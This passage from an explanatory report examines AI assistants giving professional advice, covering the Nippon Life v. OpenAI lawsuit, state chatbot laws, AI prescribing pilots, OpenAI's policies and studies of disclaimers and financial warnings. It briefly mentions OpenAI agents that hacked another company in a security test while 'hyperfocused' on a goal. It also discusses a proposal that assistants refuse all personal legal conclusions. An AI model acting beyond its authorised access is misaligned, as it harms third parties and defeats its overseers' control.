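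Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, thinks OpenAI contradicts itself by praising ChatGPT's help to people without lawyers while describing it as a program that predicts the next word. These positions conflict less than they seem to, since a book of legal forms is also useful without having any intentions. A better criticism is that ChatGPT, unlike a form book, can read a letter from your lawyer and tell you that he is manipulating you.

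Nippon has also cited OpenAI's report that its AI agents hacked another company during a 2026 security test. OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. But their behavior is weak evidence of whether ChatGPT was trying to break a settlement in January 2025.

#### How strong the three claims are

The dates are a problem for the interference claim, because Dela Torre told her lawyer on January 3 that she wanted to challenge the settlement, four days before she showed ChatGPT the lawyer's answer. ChatGPT may have encouraged her, but Nippon has to show that it induced the breach and that OpenAI knew about the contract. Nippon argues that OpenAI knew because Dela Torre typed the details into a chat. By that standard, OpenAI would also know the contents of millions of private contracts that no employee has ever seen.

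Nippon's best point on abuse of process is the number of documents Dela Torre produced. She has no legal training and says her hands are injured, so it is hard to believe that she wrote so many without help. But the claim also requires an improper motive, and Nippon describes her as angry and vengeful. Dela Torre noticed this tension and complained in a July notice that Nippon portrays her as a calculating litigant in one courtroom and a helpless "induced victim" in another.

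The unauthorized-practice claim fits the facts best. ChatGPT allegedly assessed her lawyer's advice, chose legal grounds for her motion and drafted it. Kalish thinks a friend who did the same would clearly have broken the law, and Pierga reaches a similar conclusion from *Togstad*. But Nippon sued under the Attorney Act, which applies to any "person" who practices without a license. Kalish notes that Nippon didn't use another Illinois law, from 1917, that bans corporations from providing legal services. Under that law, whether ChatGPT is a person would have mattered little.

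In an 1841 Illinois case that Kalish describes, the court said the license requirement protected litigants from the "unskillfulness of pretenders". Dela Torre was the litigant who needed that protection, and she isn't complaining about ChatGPT. Nippon can reply that licensing also protects the courts and everyone who has to answer worthless filings, since its own bill shows that bad legal advice can be expensive for someone who never asked for it.

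Kahana argues that Nippon should have treated ChatGPT as a defective product. The case would then depend on whether OpenAI could foresee that people would use ChatGPT in live disputes and whether a safer design was available. He proposes that assistants always refuse to give legal conclusions about one person's situation. That would have stopped ChatGPT from drafting the motion, but it would also stop an assistant from telling a tenant that her eviction notice is invalid, which may be what she most needs to know. The legal route is also less clear than he suggests, because Illinois generally doesn't let people use product-liability law to recover purely financial losses, and Nippon's losses are legal fees and harm to its reputation.

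The judge put OpenAI's motion on hold while the court decided whether to move the case to a judge who had handled Dela Torre's lawsuits. Kalish described the case as still pending on October 9, 2026, so no court has yet ruled on whether ChatGPT practiced law.

### New laws on chatbots that act as professionals

Some states have passed laws on AI advice without waiting for the courts. Some of these laws ban giving users a false impression, while others ban the advice itself. A notice to the user helps a company much more under the first kind of law.

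| Law | Status | What it forbids | Is a notice a defense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 489 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Terms or design features implying that a licensed human is giving the AI's health advice | Not a stated defense, but a clear notice could help show that the company implied no such thing |
| Illinois HB 1806 | In force since August 2025 | Offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | No |
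| New York S7263 | Not passed; in a Senate committee since June 2026 | Substantive chatbot advice that would be unauthorized practice if a person gave it | No; the bill rules this out expressly |

California's law restricts how a company presents its chatbot. The company may not call it a doctor or give it a name ending in "MD", and each use of a forbidden term can be a separate violation. An assistant that plainly calls itself an AI may still tell the dizzy man to halve his dose without breaking this law. The law would have covered Emilie more easily than it covers the assistants most people use.

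Illinois has stricter rules for therapy. Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, notes and similar support, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, and the provider of a general assistant might argue that it qualifies. A notice saying that the assistant doesn't provide therapy could support that argument, but it wouldn't help much if the assistant ran what looked like weekly therapy sessions.

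New York's bill is the broadest. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?* explains that it would cover medicine, law, dentistry, psychology and social work, among other professions. Dechert points to narrower laws in Illinois, Nevada and Tennessee. In the version of New York's bill that lawyers analyzed in March, users could sue for their actual losses, and for legal costs if the violation was willful. The company would have to tell users that they were talking to an AI, in type as large as the largest other text on the site, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, but this notice would not protect it from liability.

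The bill would apply to whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot. *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026) notes that it exempts developers that only license the technology. OpenAI would be liable for ChatGPT, but a hospital that built its own chatbot on an OpenAI model would be liable for that chatbot. The word "substantive" is the practical difficulty, because a cautious company might stop its assistant from answering the tenant at all, and she could not sue anyone over the help she didn't get. The bill cleared a Senate committee in March, but LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that the Senate amended it and sent it to the Rules Committee on June 5. It will lapse at the end of the year unless both chambers pass it.

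A 2025 Utah law requires mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are AI. It also gives a company a defense against a charge of unlicensed practice if the company files a written safety policy with the state and follows it, including by testing the chatbot and involving licensed therapists in its development. Because disclosure alone doesn't qualify a company for this defense, the law gives companies a reason to improve the chatbot as well as the notice.

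States can also use ordinary consumer law. Japan Today's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* reports that at least eight states sued the company in October 2026, partly over medical advice.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, challenged the advertising of DoNotPay, a subscription service that called itself "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its output was as good as a lawyer's and employed no lawyers to check it. Under an order finalized in February 2025, the company paid $193,000, had to notify past subscribers, and may not claim that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The FTC didn't have to decide whether software can practice law. DoNotPay may still generate legal documents under the order, and it can comply with the advertising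 restriction by dropping the claim.

### Authorizing the AI

A state can also allow an AI, under certain conditions, to do work reserved for licensed professionals. A Utah office can suspend particular state rules for a company during a supervised trial. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs used for chronic conditions. The list excludes controlled drugs such as opioids, and doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI handles that class alone.

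On October 5 Utah went further and let an AI from another company, Nolla Health, issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards, and after that they check a weekly sample.

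If reviewers find no serious errors in n cases, the true error rate is probably below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. A perfect record with 100 patients is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 3 percent, and one with 500 patients with a rate of up to about 0.6 percent. That much evidence seems reasonable for an acne cream, since most mistakes would mean a rash or a wasted month, but it would be far too little for a drug that can kill one patient in a thousand.

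Both pilots also avoid much of what went wrong in Bean's experiment, where people left out important symptoms. A patient who wants a renewal already has a diagnosis from a doctor, and acne is visible. So success in Utah would be weak evidence of how well an AI would handle a complaint like "chest hurt".

Little evidence has been published. Doctronic reported before the pilot that its AI's treatment plans agreed with doctors' plans in 99.2 percent of 500 telehealth cases, though its leading diagnosis matched theirs in only 81 percent. Those cases were urgent-care consultations, not renewals, and agreement with a doctor does not guarantee a good outcome for the patient. Nolla's pilot began only in October 2026. Utah can waive only its own rules. Federal law requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law", and it is debatable whether an AI with a state waiver qualifies.

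In 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most law firms in England, approved Garfield AI, a law firm built around AI. The firm helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. At launch, it charged £2 for each reminder letter. The AI takes no step without the client's approval and may not suggest case law, so it can't invent a case like *Carr v. Gateway*. Named solicitors are responsible for everything it produces, and the firm must carry the same kind of insurance as any other law firm.

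Garfield's founders planned to check every document at first and move to samples later, much as Nolla's doctors will. As with Utah's pilots, approval is evidence that the regulator found the safeguards adequate, not that clients recover more of their money. But a client who loses a claim through Garfield's negligence knows which solicitor to complain to and can claim against the firm's insurance. Dela Torre gave up similar protection when she fired her lawyers.

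## What AI companies allow and what their assistants say

Garfield needed a regulator's approval before its AI could send a debtor a letter, but the company behind a general assistant mostly decides what advice to allow. It sets limits for its customers in a usage policy and may also publish rules that it trains its models to follow. Neither document guarantees what the assistant will tell Maria.

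### Whom OpenAI's policy restricts

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), effective October 29, 2025, barred the use of its services for "tailored advice that requires a license", for example in law or medicine, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The clause did not make clear whether it applied only to users who advise other people or also to ChatGPT itself. A reader could take it to mean that ChatGPT may not advise users about their own savings.

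Many people read the clause as a ban on legal and medical advice. Kang (2025) reported in *OpenAI Sets Policy Against Legal, Medical Advice* that individuals could not use OpenAI's products to provide "any" such advice, which is much broader than the clause. Users on X claimed that ChatGPT would stop giving legal advice. Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, replied that this was "not true", according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*. He added that the model's behavior had not changed and that the terms were not new.

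The wording was older than the rumor. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*, earlier versions of the policy already had a line about advice that requires a license, and even older ones had similar notes that didn't mention licenses. The October update combined the rules for all of OpenAI's products into one document. That may explain the confusion, because a rule about serving other people now appeared in a policy addressed to everyone. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a client note from the law firm Baker Donelson, lists the clause as a key change but explains that people could still ask for legal, medical and financial advice.

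OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, is clearer. It bars "building or offering AI tools" that give others tailored advice requiring a license, again unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. OpenAI announced this version on October 21, and its changelog entry for that day doesn't mention advice. But the new policy lists the October 2025 text as its previous version, so the clause must have changed in this update. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks such documents, recorded an edit in May that affected only the page's language menu.

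On a plain reading, the two clauses restrict different people:

| Person or company | Does the 2025 clause apply? | Does the 2026 clause apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Maria, who asks about her own savings | Unclear | No |
| A friend who asks ChatGPT what Maria should do and passes on the answer | Yes, if the advice requires a license | No |
| A start-up that sells a retirement chatbot and has no licensed adviser | Yes, if the advice requires a license | Yes, if the advice requires a license |
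| OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT | No | No |

The usage policy binds the people who use OpenAI's services, which explains the last row. It doesn't stop OpenAI itself from offering an AI tool that gives tailored advice, which is a fair description of ChatGPT. OpenAI still has to obey the law, but a start-up that builds a similar chatbot on OpenAI's model can also lose access to the model for breaking the policy, even if no regulator objects.

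The start-up may find it hard to know whether it is breaking the policy. The court in the Nippon case has not yet decided whether a general chatbot's advice can count as unauthorized practice, and the answer may depend on the place. A chatbot that advises tenants without a lawyer's involvement might comply with the policy in England, where anyone may give legal advice, but breach it in Illinois. The policy also doesn't define "appropriate involvement", which could mean that a doctor approves every prescription, as for Nolla's first 100 patients, or checks a weekly sample.

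The new policy also forbids customers from stating or implying that the AI holds professional credentials or authorization. This rule resembles California's law on health chatbots but covers every profession. It would apply to an investment chatbot that claimed FCA authorization. It does not address the young investors who already believe, without anyone telling them, that AI-generated financial information is regulated.

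Another change concerns assistants that act for people. The 2025 policy required human review before anyone automated high-stakes "decisions" in areas such as finance, medicine and law. The 2026 version refers to "actions" and expressly includes transactions and submissions. Buying Fund X for Maria or filing a motion for Dela Torre could therefore fall under this rule. But the policy doesn't specify who the human reviewer must be. If the user counts, Dela Torre could have met the requirement by reading her own motion before it went to the court.

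Like OpenAI, Google and Anthropic try to shift liability to users, according to Bloomberg Government. Such terms may or may not protect a company in court.

### How OpenAI wants its models to answer

OpenAI describes the behavior it wants from its models in a document called the Model Spec. One rule in the February 2025 version was "Provide information without giving regulated advice". Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists it as a developer-level rule. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version from that October, explains that developers can override such defaults but users can't. (Developers are the companies and individuals who build products on the model.)

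So Maria could not switch the rule off by typing "I know you're not an adviser, just tell me what to buy". A bank that built an app on the model could, but OpenAI's usage policy might then require it to involve a licensed adviser. OpenAI can also act as the developer of its own products, so it could launch a finance service without this default and without changing the Spec.

Under the rule, the assistant could explain to Maria how share funds work and why her retirement date matters, but it would have to stop before "put $40,000 into Fund X". This limit protects her from a bad recommendation. It also protects OpenAI, whose October 2025 Spec lists avoiding "legal and reputational harm" to the company among its goals. But the rule can protect OpenAI without protecting Maria. An assistant could follow it by explaining share funds at length without ever mentioning credit-card debt, and Maria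 might still make an expensive mistake.

Models don't always follow the rules written for them. OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec. In Handler's test, GPT-5.4 usually gave specific guidance even when a harmless-sounding health question lacked essential facts. The test didn't measure how much of that guidance was regulated advice, but a model that gave only information would probably have offered far less of that guidance.

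In August, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). On October 29, it reorganized the whole document around five values, set out in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of these values is care, which includes following relevant professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The article also describes a new subsection on how a model should use memories and other context to understand what people want.

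Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them philosophically and practically similar. But a professional norm can require more of a model than a ban on regulated advice does. A good financial adviser asks about debts before discussing funds, so a model that followed this norm would question Maria first, while the ban alone wouldn't require it to ask her anything. The norm also favors ending with a recommendation, since giving one is an adviser's job, whereas the older rule discourages it.

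### Products that connect to personal records

While these rules were changing, the companies launched products that depend on personal facts. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Now Claude can help with your finances too* that Anthropic added personal finance features to Claude in early November 2026. OpenAI already had ChatGPT Finances. Chen (2026) notes in *Claude Personal Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances* that both can access detailed information from a user's bank accounts but have different privacy settings.

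Access to accounts could fix part of what went wrong in Maria's conversation. If she connects her credit-card account, the assistant can see that she owes $30,000 even if she doesn't mention it. If she connects only her current account, it may see just a $600 payment to the card company every month. Someone who spends $600 a month on the card and always clears the balance would make the same payment, but $550 of Maria's goes to interest, so her debt falls by only $50 a month. The assistant would have to notice that the payment is ambiguous and ask her about it.

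Bank records also cover only the past. They don't show a care home that Maria's mother hasn't moved into yet, and they may show little about Maria's future pension from her employer. Maria, and perhaps the people who built the assistant, may wrongly assume that two years of transactions give it all the relevant information.

These products may be in a weaker legal position than a plain chatbot. The FCA's hands-off approach to general assistants probably doesn't extend to tools built specifically for financial advice. A company offering a dedicated finance product in the UK could argue that the product only tracks and explains spending, but that would be hard to maintain if the product recommended a particular fund to Maria. ESMA's view on stored facts would matter too, because someone who has connected her bank account can reasonably expect the answer to reflect what is in it.

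Health products raise the same problem. ChatGPT Health can use a user's medical records, although OpenAI says it isn't meant for diagnosis or treatment. For the man whose new tablets make him dizzy, the records might show the dose, his other drugs and his last blood-pressure reading, all of which a doctor would use to decide whether to change the dose. An answer that uses more of these facts will look more like a decision about his treatment.

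OpenAI has a legal product aimed at professionals. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) describes how lawyers use the system and offers access to any ChatGPT Enterprise customer that requests it. A lawyer who checks the system's output provides the professional involvement that the usage policy calls for. A tenant with an eviction notice is unlikely to be an Enterprise customer, so she will probably use the ordinary assistant and have nobody to check the answer.

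### The fall in medical disclaimers

Sonali Sharma and two colleagues measured how often models' replies include a disclaimer that the model isn't a doctor. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, they collected 500 medical questions that people commonly search for online, with 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medication, mental health and test results. They put every question to each model three times, searched the replies for explicit disclaimers, not counting referrals, and reviewed them by hand.

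The share of replies with a disclaimer was 26.3 percent for models released in 2022, 12.4 percent for those released in 2023, 7.5 percent for 2024 and 0.97 percent for 2025. The researchers tested all the models between February and April 2025, so the figures compare older models with newer ones and don't record what people saw in 2022.

The yearly averages also combine models from different companies. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2 percent of replies, and without it that year's average would have been under 4 percent. Most of the models released in 2024 therefore already rarely gave disclaimers, and the smooth yearly decline results partly from which models the researchers chose.

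The fall is still real, because it also appears within each company's own models:

| Company | Earlier models | Model released in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 26.3%, GPT-4 16.5%, GPT-4 Turbo 14.7% | GPT-4.5 0% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash 57.2% | Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus 7.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.8% |

The study reports a similar fall in disclaimers for medical images, from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit the study's results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 68.8 percent of chest X-rays and about a quarter of mammograms and skin photographs. Averaging its results with those of three models that gave almost none yields about 10 percent. The result for written questions doesn't have this inconsistency.

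The researchers queried the models through developer APIs rather than the companies' apps, so their count leaves out any fixed notice that an app shows under the chat box, such as "AI can make mistakes". The decline they measured was in disclaimers inside the answers, which can refer to the question the person has just asked.

Nobody outside the companies knows why disclaimers became less common. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, Pat Pataranutaporn of MIT, who wasn't involved in the study, suggests a commercial motive, because without disclaimers people worry less about false medical advice and use the product more. Or companies may have seen less need for disclaimers as their models improved. Sharma and colleagues found fewer disclaimers from models that read medical images more accurately. But newer models tend to be more accurate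 and to give fewer disclaimers, so the correlation can't show that one caused the other.

### Referrals in almost every answer

*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026), published a year later, seems to show the opposite. It reports that 97 percent of replies from four models advised seeing a medical professional, and that this advice became more explicit as the questions became more urgent.

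The study used 227 messages that patients had sent to online doctors. A doctor and a psychologist sorted them by urgency, and the researchers collected 908 replies on July 5, 2025. GPT-4o then rated each reply on a five-step scale: no disclaimer, a general disclaimer, advice to see a doctor if things get worse, advice to see a doctor, and advice to do so urgently. Each reply received only the highest rating that applied.

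Most of the conflict disappears once the two methods are applied to the same replies. Suppose the dizzy man receives one of these:

| Reply | Disclaimer, as Sharma counts it? | Step on Reis's scale |
|---|---|---|
| "Dizziness is a known side effect." | No | 1 |
| "I'm an AI, not a doctor. Take half a tablet." | Yes | 2 |
| "Speak to your doctor about the dose." | No | 4 |
| "I'm an AI, not a doctor. Speak to your doctor about the dose." | Yes | 4 |

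Reis's scale gives the last two replies the same rating, so a model could drop every disclaimer and keep its score as long as it kept the referrals. Urgent questions drew stronger referrals, but the scale can't show whether they also drew more disclaimers.

Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers in Grok 3's answers to medical questions, while Reis found that 89 percent of its replies advised seeing a doctor, in some cases urgently. Since both studies tested Grok 3, differences between models can't explain that gap.

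The questions probably explain some of the difference. Sharma's team used short searches, including some about drug interactions or test results, which a model can answer without referring the user to a doctor. Reis's patients described their symptoms in 60 to 75 words on average, and the researchers kept only people who had not yet seen anyone about the problem, so a referral was the natural reply.

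The 2026 study by Flathers and colleagues also found many referrals and few disclaimers. Its disclaimer rate of 11 percent is especially low for mental health, the topic on which GPT-3.5 Turbo had included disclaimers most often, in 80.7 percent of replies.

A high rate of referrals isn't necessarily good for patients. The raters judged that online advice was enough, at least at first, for 77 of Reis's 227 messages, but three of the four models still told most of those people to see a doctor. GPT-4o gave urgent referrals in only 23 replies, two of them to people with low-urgency problems, so at least 19 of the 40 most urgent messages got a milder response. When nearly every answer includes "see a doctor," people have little reason to think the advice reflects their own symptoms, and a patient who needs to go that day may also take it as routine.

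## What warnings do in finance and consumer markets

Lawmakers required lenders, fund companies and financial advisers to warn customers long before AI assistants existed, and researchers have since tested several of these warnings. Most had very little effect, but a few had a large one, mainly because of what they told people.

### From reading a warning to acting on it

Suppose an assistant adds "This is not financial advice" to its suggestion that Maria put $40,000 into Fund X. The disclaimer can change her decision only if she notices it, understands it, believes it and thinks it applies to her. Even then, she needs a better use for the money and has to act on it.

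People drop out at every step. The table follows 1,000 people in Maria's position, using made-up rates.

| Step | Share who complete it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the warning | 60% | 600 |
| Understand it | 70% | 420 |
| Believe it | 80% | 336 |
| Think it applies to them | 50% | 168 |
| Have an alternative and take it | 50% | 84 |

Each rate applies only to people who completed the earlier steps, so the rates multiply. No step loses more than half of the people who reach it, yet only 84 in 1,000 act on the notice. If the company made the notice impossible to miss, that number would rise to 140. It would be zero at any print size if nobody had an alternative.

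Real people are less orderly than this. A red box might scare Maria away before she understands what it says. But the arithmetic shows how people can remember a warning well and still change their behavior very little. It also shows why small experiments can miss a warning's effect. If a notice cut the share of people who buy a fund from 50 to 42 percent, researchers would need about 600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop.

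### The warning the Dutch knew by heart

*Disclosure* (2019), a joint report by the Australian and Dutch financial regulators (ASIC and AFM), collects cases in which warnings worked less well than hoped. The regulators chose the cases to illustrate the limits of disclosure, so the collection can't show how often warnings fail.

Since April 2009, Dutch lenders have had to include the warning "Caution! Borrowing money costs money" in their advertisements. Within half a year, more than 80 percent of the population could recite it, and the financial regulator, the AFM, declared it a success before anyone had tested whether it changed people's behavior.

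AFM's *Caution! Borrowing money costs money* (2016) describes a test of loan warnings. For two months, a Dutch bank randomly showed visitors to its website the usual warning, a new one such as "A smart borrower checks the costs", or no warning. The groups clicked on banners about equally often and asked to borrow similar amounts. The only difference across thirteen measures of browsing was that people who saw no warning more often opened a form for changing an existing loan. With thirteen independent measures, there is about an even chance that at least one will look statistically significant by luck.

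The trial rules out a large effect on loan applications but not a modest one. In two groups of nearly 6,000 visitors each, 2.8 percent and 2.6 percent applied (AFM, 2021). Chance alone could produce a gap of about 0.6 percentage points, which is more than a fifth of the application rate. The trial also couldn't detect a slow change in attitudes to debt, since the whole country had been seeing the warning for years.

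The warning's main weakness was probably its message. Hardly anyone who shops for a loan thinks borrowing is free, so people could notice, understand and believe the warning without learning anything that would change their plans.

### Getting used to warnings

Habituation means that people respond less to something that keeps happening without consequence. Someone who has seen a disclaimer under hundreds of harmless answers may no longer notice it under a harmful one. An Australian participant in research on financial warnings admitted to glossing over them because "disclaimers are thrown everywhere on everything".

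People can also have a good reason to ignore a constant warning. Suppose 5 of every 100 answers about money contain a serious error. If the same notice appears under all 100, a reader who sees it has only a 5 percent chance of looking at a bad answer. If it appeared under 4 of the 5 bad answers and 5 of the 95 good ones, that chance would be 44 percent, and readers would have reason to pay attention to it. To place notices this selectively, the company would need a way to tell which answers were likely to be wrong.

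The AFM tested new wordings partly because borrowers might have got used to the old one. None of the new wordings worked, though they should have for at least a while if familiarity with the old one had been the whole problem. People may have become used to warnings in general, which researchers at the FCA call "warning fatigue". A simpler explanation is that the new wordings, like the old one, contained little that borrowers didn't already know. The Dutch trial can't distinguish between these two explanations.

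### When general advice feels personal

Australian advisers who give general advice must warn clients that it doesn't take their circumstances into account. For ASIC's *Financial advice* (2019), researchers asked 2,545 people to imagine phoning a bank about a $35,000 inheritance. In the scenario, an employee called Kai gives the warning and asks whether the caller wants to continue. The caller then mentions overspending and credit-card debt, and Kai suggests a term deposit, a savings account that pays interest on money left untouched for a set time.

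The joint report with the AFM says that 41 percent of participants understood the limits of such advice. The survey measured this indirectly, by asking participants to tick the duties they thought Kai had. The 41 percent are those who ticked "help you understand the limitations of the advice". This was the only correct answer, and just 7 percent ticked it alone. In 38 percent of responses, including some that also had the correct answer, participants ticked a duty to consider the caller's finances, although Kai had just said that he wouldn't.

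The survey shows that many people misunderstood their position, but because every participant read the warning, it doesn't show whether the warning helped. The results might have been worse without it.

Changing the label doesn't seem to help. ASIC's *Findings from consumer research on ‘general advice’ label* (2021) reports a test of 15 options, including no label, on 3,642 people. None made a measurable difference to participants' understanding. Participants were more likely to think that general advice was tailored to them if they had asked directly what would be best for them, given personal details, or received the advice one on one. Maria did all three, so she would have good reason to doubt a notice that the answer wasn't meant for her.

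About eight in ten participants thought it important to look for further information, whatever the label. But this was a survey answer, and people often don't do what they say they will.

### When there is nothing else to do

Australian companies that offer small, expensive loans must warn customers about the cost and mention cheaper sources of help. ASIC commissioned interviews with 30 people, 20 who had taken out such a loan and 10 who had leased household goods. The borrowers largely knew the loans were expensive and could trap them in a cycle of debt. They borrowed because they needed money immediately and saw few other ways to get it. One said, "I'd be on the streets, homeless, if I didn't have this option."

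Thirty interviews can't measure an effect, but they show why a warning may fail even with people who agree with it. The same problem could arise with "Speak to a financial adviser before you decide", because someone who can't afford an adviser may agree with the advice but be unable to follow it. The telephone number of a free, staffed debt advice line might help more than a stronger warning.

### When an adviser admits a conflict of interest

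A warning about an adviser's motives is different because it can also change how the adviser behaves. If Maria's adviser earns a commission on Fund X, disclosing it should make her trust the recommendation less. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether such disclosure protects people.

A dissertation of the same title by Cain gives the full design. In the experiment, 147 students played either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined six jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. They gave a written suggestion of each jar's value to an estimator, who saw the jar for only about ten seconds from three feet away. The researchers paid estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers for the accuracy of the estimator's guess and others for how far the guess exceeded the true value. Only some of the estimators whose advisers earned more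 for high guesses read a note about how the adviser was paid.

| Average result | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

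Disclosing the conflict of interest raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. Estimators seem to have discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, but not enough to offset the increase, and their errors grew significantly. They also earned less and their advisers earned more, though both differences fell just short of statistical significance.

Even advisers with no reason to exaggerate underestimated the value of the coins in the jars, so exaggerated advice could accidentally bring an estimator closer to the truth. The average guess after disclosure was $18.14, close to the jars' average value of $18.16, but individual guesses were further off, some much too high and others much too low.

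Cain's next experiment largely avoided this problem. It involved 261 people and the sale prices of four houses, which averaged about $190,000. Advisers suggested about $204,000 when the researchers paid them for accuracy, $236,000 when they had an undisclosed conflict of interest, and $255,000 when they had to disclose the conflict in their own handwriting. This time estimators clearly did discount the advice, which tended to improve their guesses. Disclosure still affected both sides' earnings much as it had in the earlier experiment.

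*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined two reasons why disclosure can make advice worse. Advisers may raise their suggestions to offset the discount they expect clients to apply, which is called strategic exaggeration. They may also feel freer to mislead a client who has had fair warning, an effect known as moral licensing.

Disclosure can also increase trust. Taha and Petrocelli point out in *Disclosures About Disclosures* that clients may take a disclosure as a sign of honesty. If a doctor mentions that a drug company funds her research, a patient might likewise conclude that the doctor is open, or that she must be an expert on the drug.

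Students guessing the value of coins may not behave like financial advisers, who can lose clients or a license. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that many of these experiments make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Cain is defending earlier work, but the criticism is reasonable because real advisers often believe their own biased advice and clients can't easily see the bias.

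An AI assistant presumably feels no guilt, so moral licensing would have to work through the people who design it. Maria would still be in the same position as the estimators. If she learned that the company earned a fee on Fund X, she would have reason to invest less than $40,000, but she wouldn't know whether unbiased advice would be to invest $35,000 or nothing.

### Warnings that changed what people did

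Finance provides some of the best evidence that warnings can work, and some of the clearest examples of them failing. In the United States, advertisements for mutual funds warn that "past performance does not guarantee future results", but investors still often choose the funds that did best the year before. This is usually a mistake, because a fund's good years are mostly luck, and investors pay its fees however it performs.

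Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen (2021), in *Fooled by Success*, studied when the standard warning fails. In their first experiment, 167 people imagined investing a $1,000 tax refund in one of two funds. Both had the same average past return, but only one had returns that rose every quarter. People preferred the rising fund, and more strongly when its run of increases was longer, whether or not the advertisements included the warning.

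Of the participants who had seen the warning, 81 percent recognized it afterwards, compared with 7 percent of those who hadn't. Most participants also agreed with it. But they took it to mean that past performance is a "helpful but uncertain" guide, which is a natural reading of "does not guarantee". Someone who reads it that way can fully believe the warning and still buy whatever performed best last year.

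A blunter warning, which called past performance "irrelevant", made people less willing to buy the fund. That experiment had only 120 participants and the result was barely statistically significant, but strong wording also helped in other experiments in the series. Moving the warning to the top of the advertisement did not help.

*Persistence is futile* (Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton, 2021) reports three larger experiments, with 1,600 people in all. Participants chose between a cheap fund and an expensive one 60 times, and after each choice saw how both had done. Some saw the standard warning and others saw none. In two of the experiments, a third group read that "funds with low fees have the highest future results".

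| Share of choices that went to the cheap fund | No warning | Standard warning | Warning about fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who had never bought shares | 65.9% | 66.3% | 89.4% |
| People who had bought shares | 79.2% | 78.4% | 91.0% |

Among people who had never bought shares, the warning about fees cut choices of the expensive fund by about two-thirds. The standard warning made no overall difference, and it seems to have led people with little financial knowledge to choose the expensive fund more often. Both warnings stayed on the screen throughout, and participants had to click to confirm that they had read them, so visibility and timing can't explain why only one worked.

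The experiment also made the advice unusually easy to follow, because there were only two funds and the fee appeared under each. The task took about ten minutes, too short to show whether people would still heed the warning after a year. Someone who always chose the cheap fund could expect to earn only about 30 cents more than someone who never did. For Maria, the same difference in fees on $40,000 would be $240 a year, but she would first have to find the cheap fund among thousands.

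The two regulators' report describes an earlier experiment by Hüsser, in which a strong warning affected only investors who knew little about finance. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues found that the warning about fees helped people at every level of knowledge but helped knowledgeable people more. The results may differ because Hüsser asked about expected returns and attitudes to a fund, while Weiss-Cohen and colleagues observed choices. The wording may also matter. An investor proud of picking successful funds might resist being told that success doesn't last but accept a simple instruction to compare fees.

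### Useful numbers and misleading ones

Specific information can also backfire. American credit-card statements show some customers how much to pay each month to clear the debt in three years. For Maria's $30,000 at 22 percent interest, the figure would be about $1,150. If she has been paying $600, seeing that figure might lead her to pay more. But someone who had planned to pay $3,000 might take $1,150 as the recommended amount and pay less.

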